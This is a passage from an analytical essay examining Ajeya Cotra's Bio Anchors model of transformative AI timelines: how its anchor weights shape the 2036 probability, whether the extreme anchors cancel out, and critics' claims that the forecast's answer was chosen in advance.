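The lifetime and short-horizon anchors supply about 12 of the 18 percentage points in the spreadsheet's total. If a reader cuts their combined weight from 25% to about 8% and moves the difference to "none of them", the total drops to 10%. Someone who finds those two anchors only a third as plausible as Cotra did can reject the 10% claim without changing anything else in the model.

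The model is better at setting a maximum for the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Even if the short-horizon anchor gets all 90% of the weight, that chance is only about 43%. To get above 50% with the 2020 growth assumptions, a reader has to put a lot of weight on the lifetime anchor or lower the requirements. But this maximum depends on those growth assumptions, and algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

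Karnofsky gave his own reasons for both limits. He thought the draft slightly understated the case for TAI by 2036, because it left out the feedback between AI profits and research that Cotra counted in 2022. But every story he had heard for TAI by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. Fifteen years might be too short to assemble the necessary data and training environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new method in that time.

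Cotra settled on calling the model's probabilities a rough central estimate rather than a minimum, although some of her technical advisers thought they were at the low end.

### Do the highest and lowest anchors cancel out?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander defends the average in another way. He explains that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same estimates because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

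If we average the orders of magnitude of the six anchors' medians, using Cotra's weights, we get about 10³⁴·⁶ FLOP, which is very close to the medium-horizon anchor's own median of about 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP.

But the same cancellation need not happen in 2036. An expensive anchor can't contribute less than zero by then, so it cannot offset the points that a cheap anchor adds. It can lower the total only by taking weight that another anchor would have used. This table compares the full mixture with a version that gives all 90% to the medium-horizon anchor. The rows for 2036 use different standard deviations for the neural network anchors:

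| | All six anchors | Medium horizon only |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP with a 50% chance of being enough (3 OOMs) | 8 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| Chance by 2036, standard deviation of 2 OOMs | 16% | 7% |
| Chance by 2036, standard deviation of 3 OOMs | 20% | 15% |
| Chance by 2036, standard deviation of 4.5 OOMs | 24% | 24% |

Alexander's claim holds for 2036 only if the medium-horizon anchor is very uncertain. With the narrowest spread, relying on that anchor alone cuts the probability by more than half. The full mixture's probability changes less with the spread because the short-horizon anchor's contribution barely depends on it. The medium-horizon anchor's early probability comes entirely from its lower tail, the part of the curve we know least about.

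If we drop the two most extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, and share out their weight among the others in proportion, the 20% falls only to about 19%.

### Do absurd anchors discredit the rest?

The LessWrong writer who disagreed about test-time compute also rejected the cancelling argument, using the analogy of a government economist who forecasts 2.5% growth next year. The lowest tenth of the forecast covers the return of Christ, which would end all work, and the highest tenth covers aliens sharing their technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the economist about the other 80% too.

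This writer finds the evolution anchor just as revealing, since more than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes. In the writer's view, Cotra should have seen from this that the quantity was irrelevant to how humans evolved, but she kept it in the model.

The same writer accepts that rough estimates can work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But that depends on every guess being roughly sensible. Averaging several methods helps when they are all noisy estimates of the same quantity, or when they cover a set of realistic possibilities, but not when the person choosing the possibilities has no good way to tell which are realistic.

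The criticism is partly unfair to the evolution anchor, because an upper bound can be far above the true value and still be valid. Removing this anchor and dividing its weight among the others would raise the 2036 probability by about two percentage points, so it did not inflate the early probability.

The broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Cotra relied on the same kind of judgement when she gave the short-horizon anchor 20%, and no experiment in 2020 could have shown whether 10% or 40% was better. But a poor estimate at one end doesn't show that the others are poor, because each anchor has its own argument. The case for the short-horizon anchor is based on how neural networks learn and doesn't depend on facts about nematodes.

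The writer's final argument is that Yudkowsky's forecast turned out much better than Cotra's, but Yudkowsky gave no probability in the dialogue, for 2036 or any other year, that could be scored against hers. He said only that he seemed to be acting as if his median were well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten cites one figure from elsewhere, a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, since Cotra's forecast was clearly too late. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

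### Was the answer chosen in advance?

A model with this many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date, so several critics suspected that the date came before the inputs. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. In 2020, Cotra's median of 2050 was exactly 30 years away. Yudkowsky joked that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" made this possible, and suggested that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress was one.

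Karnofsky thought this exaggerated both Platt's law and the match to it. His own median forecast for TAI was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same draft and expected TAI within 15 years. A reader who fitted a trend line to past forecasts found it matched the law poorly unless he left out every forecast of a date after 2100.

The suspicion is more specific for 2036. Karnofsky had claimed a probability of at least 10% in 2016, and four years later Cotra, a researcher at the organisation he co-founded, arrived at 15%. That result would have been convenient, but none of these critics offers evidence that she aimed for it, and her conservative version gives only 2%.

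In 2026 a commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure may have determined the answer without anyone intending it. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. As evidence, the commenter cited her 2022 update, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her, even though she attributed most of it to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

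Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less suspicious. He said that Cotra had only one relevant study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient figure, and that most of her other inputs turned out about right. The commenter answered that the 2022 update lists several reasonable changes that would have made the date earlier, so she must have had freedom to choose in 2020 as well.

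The commenter's argument is stronger. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source found, which lowered the 2036 figure from about 30% to 18%. She had reasons for the adjustment, but she also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward". One discretionary choice could therefore change the early probability by more than ten points, though this doesn't show that she made it to reach a particular answer.

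In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said that she had concentrated on the structure of the model and had not settled many of its inputs. She also published a template spreadsheet that readers could fill in themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through the inputs one by one, changing those he thought were wrong, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky saw this as proof of his point. He argued that if the same model gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people have an intuition first and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

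An adjustable spreadsheet can't rule out bias, since critics object to the very freedom to adjust it. But Cotra's caveats did help outsiders find the weak input, her forecast of algorithmic progress. The critic nostalgebraist used them to point out how little evidence lay behind it.
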